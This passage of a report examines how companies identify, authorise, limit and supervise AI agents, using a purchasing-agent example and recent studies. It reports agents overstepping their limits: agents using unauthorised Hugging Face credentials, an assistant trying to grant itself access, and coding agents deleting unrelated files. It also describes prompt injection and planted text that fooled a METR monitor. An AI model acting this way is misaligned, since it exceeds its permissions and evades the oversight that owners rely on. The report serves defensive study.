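The manager may need to withdraw the agent's authority before it expires, perhaps because the agent keeps ordering the wrong parts. In South and colleagues' design, the manager would revoke the delegation token. Any service that checked the address in the token would then find that the token was no longer valid, but a service that didn't check would keep accepting it until it expired.

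Under the intersection rule, withdrawing the purchasing agent's grant also ends its sub-agents' authority, because the chain no longer has a valid grant in the middle and the intersection is empty. But the sub-agents' technical access can last longer. Suppose the manager revokes the purchasing agent's token at 10:00, but a sub-agent holds a separate token that expires at 10:30. A supplier that checks only the sub-agent's token will accept the sub-agent's orders until 10:30.

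The company could ask suppliers to check every grant in the chain for each order. This would close the gap but take longer, and orders would stop whenever the checking service was down. Or the company could give sub-agents tokens that last only a minute or so, and accept that a revoked sub-agent may still place one last order.

Ibrahim and Li propose storing grants as links in a graph, which the system checks each time an agent makes a request. If the manager deleted the link to the purchasing agent, the sub-agent would lose its path back to the manager. But if the sub-agent also worked for the warehouse manager, it would keep the authority it got through that path, so whoever revokes a grant needs to know what other grants remain.

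Revoking an agent's authority doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a sub-agent loses its authority after ordering goods but before paying for them, the supplier is still owed money and somebody has to make the payment. More tasks are left unfinished when the manager leaves the company, because ending the manager's authority also ends that of every agent below. A successor then has to issue new grants.

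The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists dormant credentials and identities left behind by decommissioned agents among the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also lists "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

Many credentials work for anyone who holds them. In *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that companies often leave such keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. They found working Hugging Face credentials that nobody had authorised them to use, and shared access information with one another.

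One remedy is to tie a token to a secret key, which the agent must prove it holds each time it uses the token. A thief who copies only the token then can't use it. NIST recommends a standard for this called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, along with short-lived tokens that each work for only one service. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

### Central and decentralised identity

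South and colleagues' main design depends on an OpenID provider to vouch for users and agents. This is practical because well-tested software already exists for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to a particular service. But the provider can see which services an agent uses, and an agent that deals with many suppliers may need a separate sign-in for each.

A decentralised identifier (DID) doesn't need a central provider. An agent's operator creates it from a public key, and the agent proves it owns the identifier by signing with the matching private key. A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims that an issuer gives to a holder, who can show it to anyone. The company could issue its agent a credential with the details of its authority, and the agent could show each supplier only the relevant ones. The supplier could check the signature without going through the company's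 login service, but would still need to find out whether the company had revoked the credential.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central identifiers suit agents badly. A central system depends on a registrar everybody trusts and on lasting identities, but operators can copy or retire agents in moments, across platforms that don't trust one another. They conclude that only self-created identifiers can be unique in this setting. This is probably right for open markets with no common authority, but it is less persuasive for a company's own agents, because the company can act as the registrar and give each new agent an identifier automatically.

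Decentralised identifiers also don't establish whether the supplier is dealing with Example Components, which is what it most needs to know. A DID proves that its holder has a certain key, but a fraudster can create a valid DID as easily as the company can. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register identifiers at negligible cost. To connect the key to the company, the supplier still needs a credential from an issuer it already trusts, such as a bank or a public register of companies, although a decentralised system gives it more choice about which issuer to trust.

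An operator can also replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's identifier. Ramil and colleagues propose tying each identity to a fingerprint of the model and to measurements of how the agent behaves, which would reveal a secret swap. This seems excessive for most purchases, since a supplier mainly cares who will pay.

South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two systems to be the most practical, with a verifiable credential placed inside an ordinary OpenID token. SpruceID, an identity software company, has asked NIST to run a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation and verifiable credentials on security, running costs and how well each handles large numbers of agents. This would be useful because the arguments on both sides so far rest mostly on how the systems are designed.

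### Shared accounts, several users and fixed scopes

Many people skip delegation and give an agent their own login, which NIST describes as common. Companies also let agents use service accounts, which are meant for software rather than people and which several programs may share. In both cases, the agent can do anything the account allows, and the logs don't show whether the agent or someone or something else acted.

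Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. With a shared administrator account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have shown a grant that looked legitimate, with no record of who wanted it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its rights for the wrong person.

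An agent with several users faces a version of this problem even if it has its own account. For example, an office assistant might serve both the finance director, who may see everyone's salary, and a warehouse clerk, who may not. If the assistant holds all the rights that any of its users needs, the clerk can use it to find out the director's salary. It should use only the rights of the person making each request. When it prepares a document for both, it should include only what both may see.

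Even this isn't enough if the assistant has a memory. It might read the payroll for the director in the morning, then use what it remembers to answer the clerk in the afternoon without opening a file that would trigger a check. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and personal use, so that services can refuse requests that cross between them. The company would need to separate the assistant's memory in the same way.

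Fixed scopes are also a problem because an agent may find halfway through a task that it needs another file or tool. When a traveller connects a calendar to an airline, by contrast, both sides know in advance what access the calendar will need. A scope wide enough for every task an agent might do gives it far too much access for most of them, while a narrow one repeatedly interrupts its work. Ibrahim and Li say the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, has the same limitation because it relies on a version of OAuth that handles scopes in much the same way.

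One solution is to give an agent permission for a single action. In the Biometric Update article's main example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and her confirmation allows that agent to make one request for viewing access to that dashboard for her account. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express permissions this precise. The drawback is that people who see too many confirmations begin to approve them without reading.

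Ibrahim and Li prefer to attach conditions to a grant and check them whenever the agent acts. For instance, an employee might let an agent read her email only while it is running inside the company's network. She then doesn't have to approve each message, but somebody has to foresee which conditions will matter. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and with tests of how much delay it adds on large artificial sets of permissions. Those tests can't show whether real companies would write good conditions.

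### Standards at the end of 2026

Companies can already build much of this for their own agents. OAuth is widely used, and a standard called SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. NIST regards both as a sound starting point for business use. Newer specifications are meant to fill some of the gaps. One of them, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents.

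Methods for identifying consumer agents are less developed. A shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST says the work is in its early phases.

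NIST began its own project on the subject in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could work for agents. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the centre received around 650 responses. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards for agents than creating new ones. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, wrote in its response that the identity systems agents depend on are still maturing.

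In October, NIST followed this with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions should be separate from whatever it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't satisfy all ten.

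In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description. It plans demonstrations for both businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. Until companies adopt a common format, a supplier that wants proof of the purchasing agent's authority will have to agree with Example Components on what the token contains and how to check it.

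## How stated limits are enforced and what enforcement misses

A signed token can prove that the purchasing agent has a £5,000 limit, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying £7,200. Preventing that payment requires an enforcement point, a part of the system that checks each action against the agent's limits and can block it before it takes effect.

### From tool call to payment

Suppose the agent tries to pay a £7,200 invoice without approval. The language model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool and gives the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. Other software then carries out the call in stages, and most of these stages can include a check:

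| Stage | What happens | What a check here can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the tool call | The model may decline to write it, but nothing forces it to |
| Harness | Reads the call and passes it on | Compare the call with the task, or ask the manager to approve it |
| Gateway | Forwards calls from all the company's agents to their tools | Apply the same rules to every agent and keep running totals |
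| Payment tool | Adds the bank credential and instructs the bank | Refuse amounts or payees outside fixed limits |
| Bank | Moves the money | Refuse payments above a cap on the credential |

Once the bank has moved the money, a check can only reveal the mistake.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should authorise each tool call separately. A company that gives an agent a broad credential in the morning and trusts the agent all day has decided what to allow before knowing what the agent will request.

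The best place for a check depends on what information it needs. A check in the harness can use the conversation to identify which invoice the manager asked the agent to pay, but it covers only calls that pass through the harness. If the agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the bank credential, it may be able to reach the bank another way. A cap at the bank covers every route, but the bank doesn't know which purchases the manager has approved. The company would do best to keep the credential inside the payment tool, where the agent can't read it, and to check payments at more than one stage.

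A company that checks its agent's payments through a gateway also has to decide what happens when a check breaks down. A gateway that lets calls through while its rules are unavailable gives no protection. Blocking every call is safer against fraud, but suppliers go unpaid until someone repairs the gateway.

### Prompt instructions and system controls

The easiest way to impose a limit is to write it in the agent's prompt: "Never pay more than £5,000 without approval." The model will often comply, but it may misread an invoice, lose track of the instruction during a long task or be misled by prompt injection. A payment tool that rejects any unapproved payment above £5,000 enforces the limit regardless of what the model has read.

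IMDA therefore recommends system-level controls that follow fixed logic, especially for higher-risk actions. Instead of telling an agent not to use a tool, a company can block the tool or make it read-only. If the agent has to follow a procedure, the company can build the order of the steps into the software. IMDA also notes that users tend to write prompt safeguards inconsistently, whereas a system-level rule can be the same for everyone.

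The self-published paper *can is not may*, which has not been peer reviewed, reports 7,427 trials with four language models in 54 scenarios. When only the prompt stated the limits and the scenario put social pressure on the agent, 18.3% of unauthorised actions went through. The rate ranged from 1% for one model to 40% for another. An external program that checked every tool call let none through, which is expected because it was designed to block whatever its rules classed as unauthorised. The range between models is more useful to a deployer, since it suggests that the same prompt could become much less effective after a change of model.

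A company can also have a second model review each call. IMDA considers model-based safeguards most effective for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content. But a check for harmful content can miss unauthorised actions, because a forbidden payment can look as harmless as a permitted one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested eight AI reviewer configurations on 160 inputs. Two were correct every time. Qwen3Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, allowed every permitted request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

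A reviewing model can also be misled by the text it reviews. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's monitor scored each tool call out of ten and held any call scoring three or more until a person approved or rejected it. When METR's testers planted misleading text, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored below three. An AI reviewer is therefore useful alongside a fixed limit on payments, but a poor substitute for it.

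### How AgentBound enforces a manifest

Website owners who publish agent-permissions.json have to rely on agents to obey it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a manifest that software enforces on MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run with the full rights of the agent that starts them, so a weather tool might be able to read private files.

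AgentBound restricts a server in four steps:

1. The server's developer lists the capabilities it needs in a manifest. These come from a fixed vocabulary, adapted from Android's app permissions, that includes reading files, using the network and recording sound.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows these general capabilities to specific permissions. "Read files" might become "read this folder", and "use the network" might become "contact this website".
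3. AgentBox, the enforcement program, starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the folders and settings the user has approved. A firewall blocks connections to all other addresses.
4. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBox stops the server from running.

In one example, an agent writes documentation for a company's software. One server reads the code and another fetches pages from a documentation website. An attacker plants instructions in a tool's description, telling the model to erase the code and send a copy elsewhere. Even if the model follows them, the attack fails because the first server can't overwrite the code and the second can't contact the attacker's website.

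Bühler and colleagues had an AI agent draft manifests for 296 popular MCP servers from their source code, then sent 96 of the drafts to the developers. They report that 80.9% were correct, but that figure covers only 21 responses, in which 17 developers accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Another four were still discussing it, and about three-quarters of the developers never replied.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The AI drafts matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.5%), and on every entry for 28 of the servers. Many of the entries were easy, since few servers need a camera or microphone. But the drafts seem good enough to save developers time, provided somebody checks them.

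In the security tests, AgentBox blocked all nine attacks that tried to use files, connections or other system resources outside the server's permissions. It added at most 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation, plus a few hundred milliseconds when a server started. These results depend on the container software being secure.

AgentBox couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the agent's permissions. In one of them, an attacker planted text instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through another account, using a service the agent was allowed to use. The purchasing agent would have the same weakness. AgentBound could restrict the agent's payment tool to contacting only the bank, but its permission vocabulary has no terms for amounts or payees, so the tool would still need its own check for the £5,000 limit.

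### A payroll agent with a spending ceiling

Singapore's framework includes a case in which the enforced limits cover money. Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. IMDA publishes the company's own description of the case, which includes no test results.

According to Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a credential to the agent before each payroll run. The credential sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and a cap on the combined bank transfer equal to total base salaries plus a margin.

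The agent works with reference codes and never receives sensitive data such as salaries or bank details. That data stays in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software can't read. Every action the agent takes passes through this environment, which blocks and logs any action the credential doesn't authorise.

The design has two advantages over a limit in a prompt. The model has no control over the check, and the ceiling applies to the whole transfer, so the agent can't exceed it by making many small salary payments in the same run. But the ceiling alone wouldn't catch an overpayment that fits within the margin. The hardware will also enforce an incorrect contribution rate if the director enters one.

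### Permission systems for individual users

People who use agents at home or at work often can't build controls like these and have to rely on the settings in the product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They looked for three qualities:

- **Low effort for the user.** Twelve systems aim for this, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from a request.
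- **Formal specification.** Eleven systems express their rules in a precise form, such as mathematical logic.
- **Deterministic enforcement.** In twelve systems, ordinary software or the user decides whether an action complies, rather than an AI model.

None of the 21 fully achieves all three aims of reducing users' effort, enforcing limits deterministically and specifying them formally. Of the 12 that reduce users' effort, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal specifications, but none has both. The aims are hard to combine because a model that turns ordinary language into precise rules may misinterpret the original wording, as with delegation tokens.

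Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users often had to choose between approving a stream of requests and trusting an AI reviewer that gave them little information or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser.

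The commercial agents were better than most of the research systems at letting users change permissions later. Because the products are closed-source, Michael and Roesner had to judge enforcement mostly from how the agents behaved, and the companies may have changed the agents since.

### Working out which permissions a task needs

A company could save effort by having a model work out the permissions for each task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. "Least privilege" means that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. The paper's benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. For each task, a model reads the instruction, examines the computer's files and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the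 correct permissions in advance. Test programs then check whether the agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack would succeed.

Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unnecessary or exposed sensitive files. Telling a model to be stricter would not solve the problem, because it might remove even more of the permissions the task needs. More reasoning time didn't help either, and only made each model more consistent in making its own kind of mistake.

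Having the model write the policy in two steps improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. The model first listed everything the agent might need for the task, then checked whether each permission was justified and whether it exposed anything sensitive. The method looks promising for first drafts, but a company would still need to check the policy before relying on it.

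Training can also make an agent use less of the access it has. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid using authority that a task didn't require. In a study of 400 tasks, the rate of unnecessary use fell by 6.99 percentage points. Tu and Tu recommend this training as an extra layer of protection, not as a replacement for permission checks or isolation.

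An agent can't misuse a payroll credential it never receives, however capable it is. Limiting permissions to what each task needs is more practical for agents than for staff. Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because issuing new ones for every task would take too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

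An agent may need access for one step that it doesn't need for the next. *Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses this for coding agents with a monitor called PORTICO, which grants access to a file for one step and withdraws it when the step ends. The agent can ask only for access that the task's rules already foresee, so someone still has to predict what it might need.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

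The £12,000 invoice that the purchasing agent pays in three parts of £4,000 would pass a payment tool that compares only the amount of each payment with the £5,000 limit. If aᵢ is the amount of payment i, the tool checks that

aᵢ ≤ £5,000

whereas the company's rule requires that, for all payments towards the same purchase,

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ £5,000

The two checks give different results from the second payment on:

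| Payment | Amount | Check on each payment | Total requested | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £4,000 | Allowed | £4,000 | Allowed |
| Second | £4,000 | Allowed | £8,000 | Blocked |
| Third | £4,000 | Allowed | £12,000 | Blocked |

The check on the total works, but only after the first £4,000 has been paid. The company could avoid this by comparing the full invoice with the limit before paying any of it.

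Deciding which payments belong together is harder. Grouping them by invoice number works if the supplier sends one invoice, but not if it sends three for the same machine. Grouping them by supplier and week would catch that case, but would also hold up three unrelated orders. The system must also count a payment as soon as it approves it, before the bank finishes processing it. Otherwise, two payments requested at the same moment could each be approved against a total that leaves out the other.

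According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents are limits on combined actions and enforcement while the agent is running. Keeping a total of one company's payments is ordinary accounting, so limits on combined actions are difficult mostly when the actions are of different kinds or pass through different systems.

Suppose a purchasing agent is authorised to read confidential price agreements and to email suppliers. It shouldn't send one supplier another's prices, but a system that checks each permission separately will allow both actions. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built a system with explicit rules for such combinations. It can allow network access for a weather query but refuse it once the agent has read sensitive data. They tested three versions in 20 scenarios, one based on formal logic, one on hand-written checks and one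 on a language model. All three classified every scenario correctly with the full set of rules. Results were substantially worse without the rules on combinations and on whether tools behaved as declared, which shows that these rules mattered, but 20 scenarios are too few to show how the system would perform in a real company.

Dangerous combinations of permissions can also be spread across agents. One agent might be able to read the price agreements and another to email suppliers, with both able to use a shared folder. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes examining all of an organisation's agents together at the design stage to find such combinations. The organisation could then separate the permissions or require approval where they combine. The analysis depends on knowing which agents exist and what each can do.

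### When a permitted action has the wrong purpose

An action can satisfy every limit and still have nothing to do with the task. If a manager asks the purchasing agent to replace worn drill bits, and it also buys a £900 cabinet from an approved supplier, the payment tool will allow the purchase because it breaks no limit. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the general point that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

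Agents can do more than the user asked even when nobody attacks them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive harmless requests but also delete unrelated files, wipe an old backup of credentials or rewrite settings that the user never mentioned. Access controls don't stop these actions because the agents' technical permissions cover them.

One defence is to derive the permitted actions from the request. *PAuth* describes a prototype that works out which calls each service should receive for a given task and records where every value in those calls came from. For a payment, the bank's system could then confirm that the amount came from the invoice the manager had named. In tests, the prototype completed all the harmless tasks without extra permissions and raised a warning whenever the researchers inserted an unrelated operation. This approach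 suits precise requests best, because a vague one such as "sort out the workshop" could justify almost any action, whereas "pay invoice 1047" leads to a short list of expected calls.

Some violations of purpose can't be found in a single action or even a single task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings. Its user allows it to reveal when she is free or busy, but not why. One of her appointments is a confidential job interview. If the assistant offers different times because of the interview, its choice reveals something about the reason, even though she is free at every time it offers.

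The rule it breaks is about pairs of runs. For any two runs t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and free/busy(t) = free/busy(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

If the request and the free times stay the same, changing the reason for an appointment mustn't change what the assistant offers. Any single run satisfies this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run, including two runs that together break the rule. A better model wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the other run. The monitor could block every message sent after the assistant has read the full calendar, but that would also block many harmless messages.

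Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as monitors. The models almost always approved the actions when shown them one at a time, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together. A company could test the assistant this way by giving it the same calendar several times and changing only the reasons for the appointments. It would need many runs, because a language model's answers vary even when the input is the same. An assistant that picks randomly among free slots breaks the rule above without revealing anything, so the test should measure whether the reason changes how often the assistant offers each slot. None of the six monitoring systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way.

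The result applies to this kind of leak, not to every misuse of an agent. For many purchases, a simpler check is enough, such as whether a purchase order exists for the goods. But the result does mean that a company can't rely on a monitor's approval of each action to promise that its agent uses information only for the stated purpose.

### The cost of precise rules

Simple rules take little time to write. Two researchers wrote manifests by hand for *AgentBound*, each spending eight hours on 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. But those manifests only state which resources a server needs, such as the network or the file system. A rule that each payment must match an order requires the company to keep its orders in a form that software can read, link them to invoices and decide how to handle part deliveries and price changes. For rules about purpose, Pandey and colleagues expect that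 specifying what an agent may reveal can take substantial human judgement.

Rules also depend on up-to-date information. In an example from Zabolotnii, an agent prepares a medication order using an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. Every tool call is permitted, but the order could still harm the patient. Zabolotnii proposes blocking an action unless all the required conditions hold, including that the information is recent and that a qualified person is available for any compulsory review. The purchasing agent would need a similar check on its supplier list, because a payment to a supplier the company dropped last week would still be approved if the agent were using last month's list.

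Companies may also underestimate the work of testing their rules. Zabolotnii tested a set of checks for coding agents on 87 unsafe changes he had written himself. The checks let seven through at first and none after he improved them. He then had another company's AI model write new cases without seeing the checks. Excluding faulty cases and those the checks weren't meant to cover, the checks let through 16 of 62 unsafe changes. The cases were artificial, so this figure doesn't predict failures in real use, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to have someone other than the author test a company's rules.

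Stricter rules can also block harmless actions. When Ravindran and Deochake gave ToolGuardian more evidence about the tools it was vetting, it detected more risky behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools. A blocked payment may delay the purchasing company by only a day, whereas a blocked medication order may leave a hospital patient without treatment. Deployers therefore have to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a wrongly blocked one, and the result will differ between an agent's tools. For the purchasing agent, a running total on payments and a locked list of bank details are probably worth the effort, but a detailed rule for every catalogue it may read probably isn't.

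## How people in an organisation supervise agents

Enforcement points check only the agents that somebody has connected to them. A salesperson might set up an agent, give it a password to the customer database and then forget about it. No one else knows the agent exists, so its actions go unreviewed. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of such agents "agent sprawl". An organisation can limit this sprawl with an agent register, a central list of its agents that records each one's owner, purpose and permissions.

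### The agent register

IMDA recommends that one central system issue each agent's identity and track the agent's permissions. The organisation can then see which agents it has and remove identities it no longer needs. Each identity should be linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. An identity linked to a supervising agent should also be linked to a person, because an agent can't be held accountable for a mistake.

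The purchasing agent's disclosure entry already gives its purpose, limits and expiry date. For its own use, the company needs to add details such as these:

| Item | Register entry for Purchasing agent 01 |
|---|---|
| Owner | The IT systems manager, who maintains the agent and its settings |
| Sponsor | The finance director, who answers for the agent's use and decides whether the company still needs it |
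| Approver | The purchasing manager, or a named deputy during absences |
| Model and instructions | The current version of each and the date of its last change |
| Tools and access | Purchase orders and invoices (read only); order form and payment tool (write); location of the bank credential |
| Supervision | Approval of purchases above £5,000; monthly check of a sample of smaller ones |
| Review | Last review on 1 October 2026; next due before the agent's authority and credentials expire on 31 December 2026 |

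*Control 2.12*, an unofficial guide to supervising agents under US brokerage rules, says Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, has separate roles for owners, sponsors and managers. Sponsors oversee an agent for the business but aren't authorised to make technical changes to it. A finance director who sponsors an agent couldn't quietly give it access to more accounts. The owner still could, so the system should notify the sponsor of every change to the agent's access.

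The expiry date works best if the identity system disables the agent's credentials on that day. Renewal should also take some effort. If the finance director can renew 40 agents with one click, the date will do little to remove agents that nobody uses.

An entry can become wrong without anybody editing it. The provider may replace the model, the IT department may add a tool, or an update may give an existing tool a new function, such as letting the payment tool issue refunds. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which events should trigger a review, including changes to models, tools, the business or the law, and signs that the agent is performing worse. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as refined prompts, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

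Companies should classify a change to an agent by its effect, because a small edit can matter a great deal. Deleting the sentence "Ask the manager before ordering from a new catalogue" changes only the prompt, but it gives the agent more autonomy.

Software can find many outdated entries by comparing the register with the agents' actual permissions every night, and it can send any differences to the owner. It won't find an agent that runs under an employee's own login, because that agent has no separate identity to compare. The company has to look for those agents in other ways, such as checking which AI services its staff pay for.

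### Matching supervision to the action

The register entry should help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent. IMDA bases the level of supervision on how much harm a failure would do and how likely one is. The harm depends partly on the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. Failure is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, does complex work, reads material from outsiders or works with many other agents. IMDA gives no weights for these factors, so two companies could reasonably rate the same agent differently.

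It helps to rate each action separately, because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous things. For the purchasing agent, the company might decide as follows:

| Action | Reversibility | Severity of a mistake | Scope | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a quote | No need to reverse it | A wasted email | One supplier | Monthly sample |
| Buy goods for up to £5,000 | Only if the supplier agrees | Unwanted goods or a lost payment | One purchase | Larger monthly sample, plus alerts for unusual purchases |
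| Buy goods for more than £5,000 | Only if the supplier agrees | A large loss | One purchase | Approval before payment |
| Add a supplier | Easy to remove from the list, but payments already made may be lost | Repeated payments to a fraudster | Every later purchase from that supplier | Agent not allowed to do it |

The last row shows why reversibility isn't enough on its own. Anyone with access can remove a name from a list in seconds, but the agent may have paid a fraudster several times before anyone does.

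The company should check more routine actions when mistakes are more likely. If the agent starts reading suppliers' emails as well as their invoices, attackers have another way to reach it with prompt injection, so the monthly sample should grow even though the spending limits haven't changed.

### Four methods of human oversight

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit in May 2026 on supervising firms' use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding. As Mondaq, a legal news service, summarises it, the toolkit defines four degrees of human involvement:

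- **Human in control:** the system can't act on its own output, and a person chooses whether to use it.
- **Human in the loop:** the system acts only if a person approves.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a person disapproves.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts without human involvement.

When a person is "in the loop", an agent waits for their approval before acting, whereas when they are "on the loop", it acts unless they stop it. If a purchasing manager is away at lunch, for example, a payment waits under the first arrangement and goes out under the second.

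Bank of Singapore has an example of a human in control. Its agents read customers' tax returns and company reports, then draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. Staff check the draft, and the agents make no decisions about whether to accept the customer. For agents that do act, companies have four main methods of oversight:

| Method | IOSCO's term | What it requires | How it fails |
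|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | In the loop | A qualified reviewer whenever the agent is working | Work piles up, or the reviewer approves requests without reading them |
| Approval at set checkpoints | In the loop at the checkpoints and out of it elsewhere | Rules that identify consequential actions, and software that stops the agent there | A harmful action falls between the checkpoints |
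| Live monitoring with power to stop | On the loop, if there is time to object | Reliable alerts, somebody on duty and a stop that works | The action finishes before anyone reacts, or no alert appears |
| Review afterwards | Out of the loop | Good records, a suitable sample and a way to correct mistakes | The review finds harm that nobody can undo |

Requiring approval before each action gives people the most control in theory, but few users tolerate it for long. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking and by default needs approval to edit them or run commands. Permission to edit lasts for the rest of the session, while permission for a command can be permanent within a project. After a few days, a user has mostly approved kinds of action rather than individual actions. CodeBuddy does ask again if a previously approved command looks suspicious.

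IMDA recommends checkpoints that require approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints. For the purchasing agent, a £4,900 payment to a supplier that normally receives £200 would be below the £5,000 threshold but would still need approval as unusual behaviour. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

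Live monitoring works only if staff have time to intervene. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). If a payment takes two seconds, a person watching a screen is too late to stop it and can stop only later ones. A company could hold every payment for an hour before sending it, which would give a manager time to object and would rarely inconvenience a supplier.

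The person on duty also needs to know when to look. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Shankar points out that many of its examples rely on the supervised system to alert a person, for instance when its output has a low confidence score. A wrong output with a high confidence score would not trigger that alert. The company should therefore have some alerts from other sources, such as the payment gateway's running totals or the bank.

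People can't follow everything that hundreds of agents do, even with good alerts. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the main concerns about multi-agent systems. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB expects firms to need AI monitors that alert people when agents drift outside their limits. The institution and its staff would remain accountable.

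Whoever is on duty must be able to stop the agent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI laboratories, but its definition of control also applies here. It requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. The paper calls a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The company can test the purchasing agent's stop on a quiet morning by calling the finance desk and timing how long payments continue.

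### Three tiers at Dayos

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, matches its methods of oversight to the type of work. It replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent that reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers, which IMDA describes in its framework:

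| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
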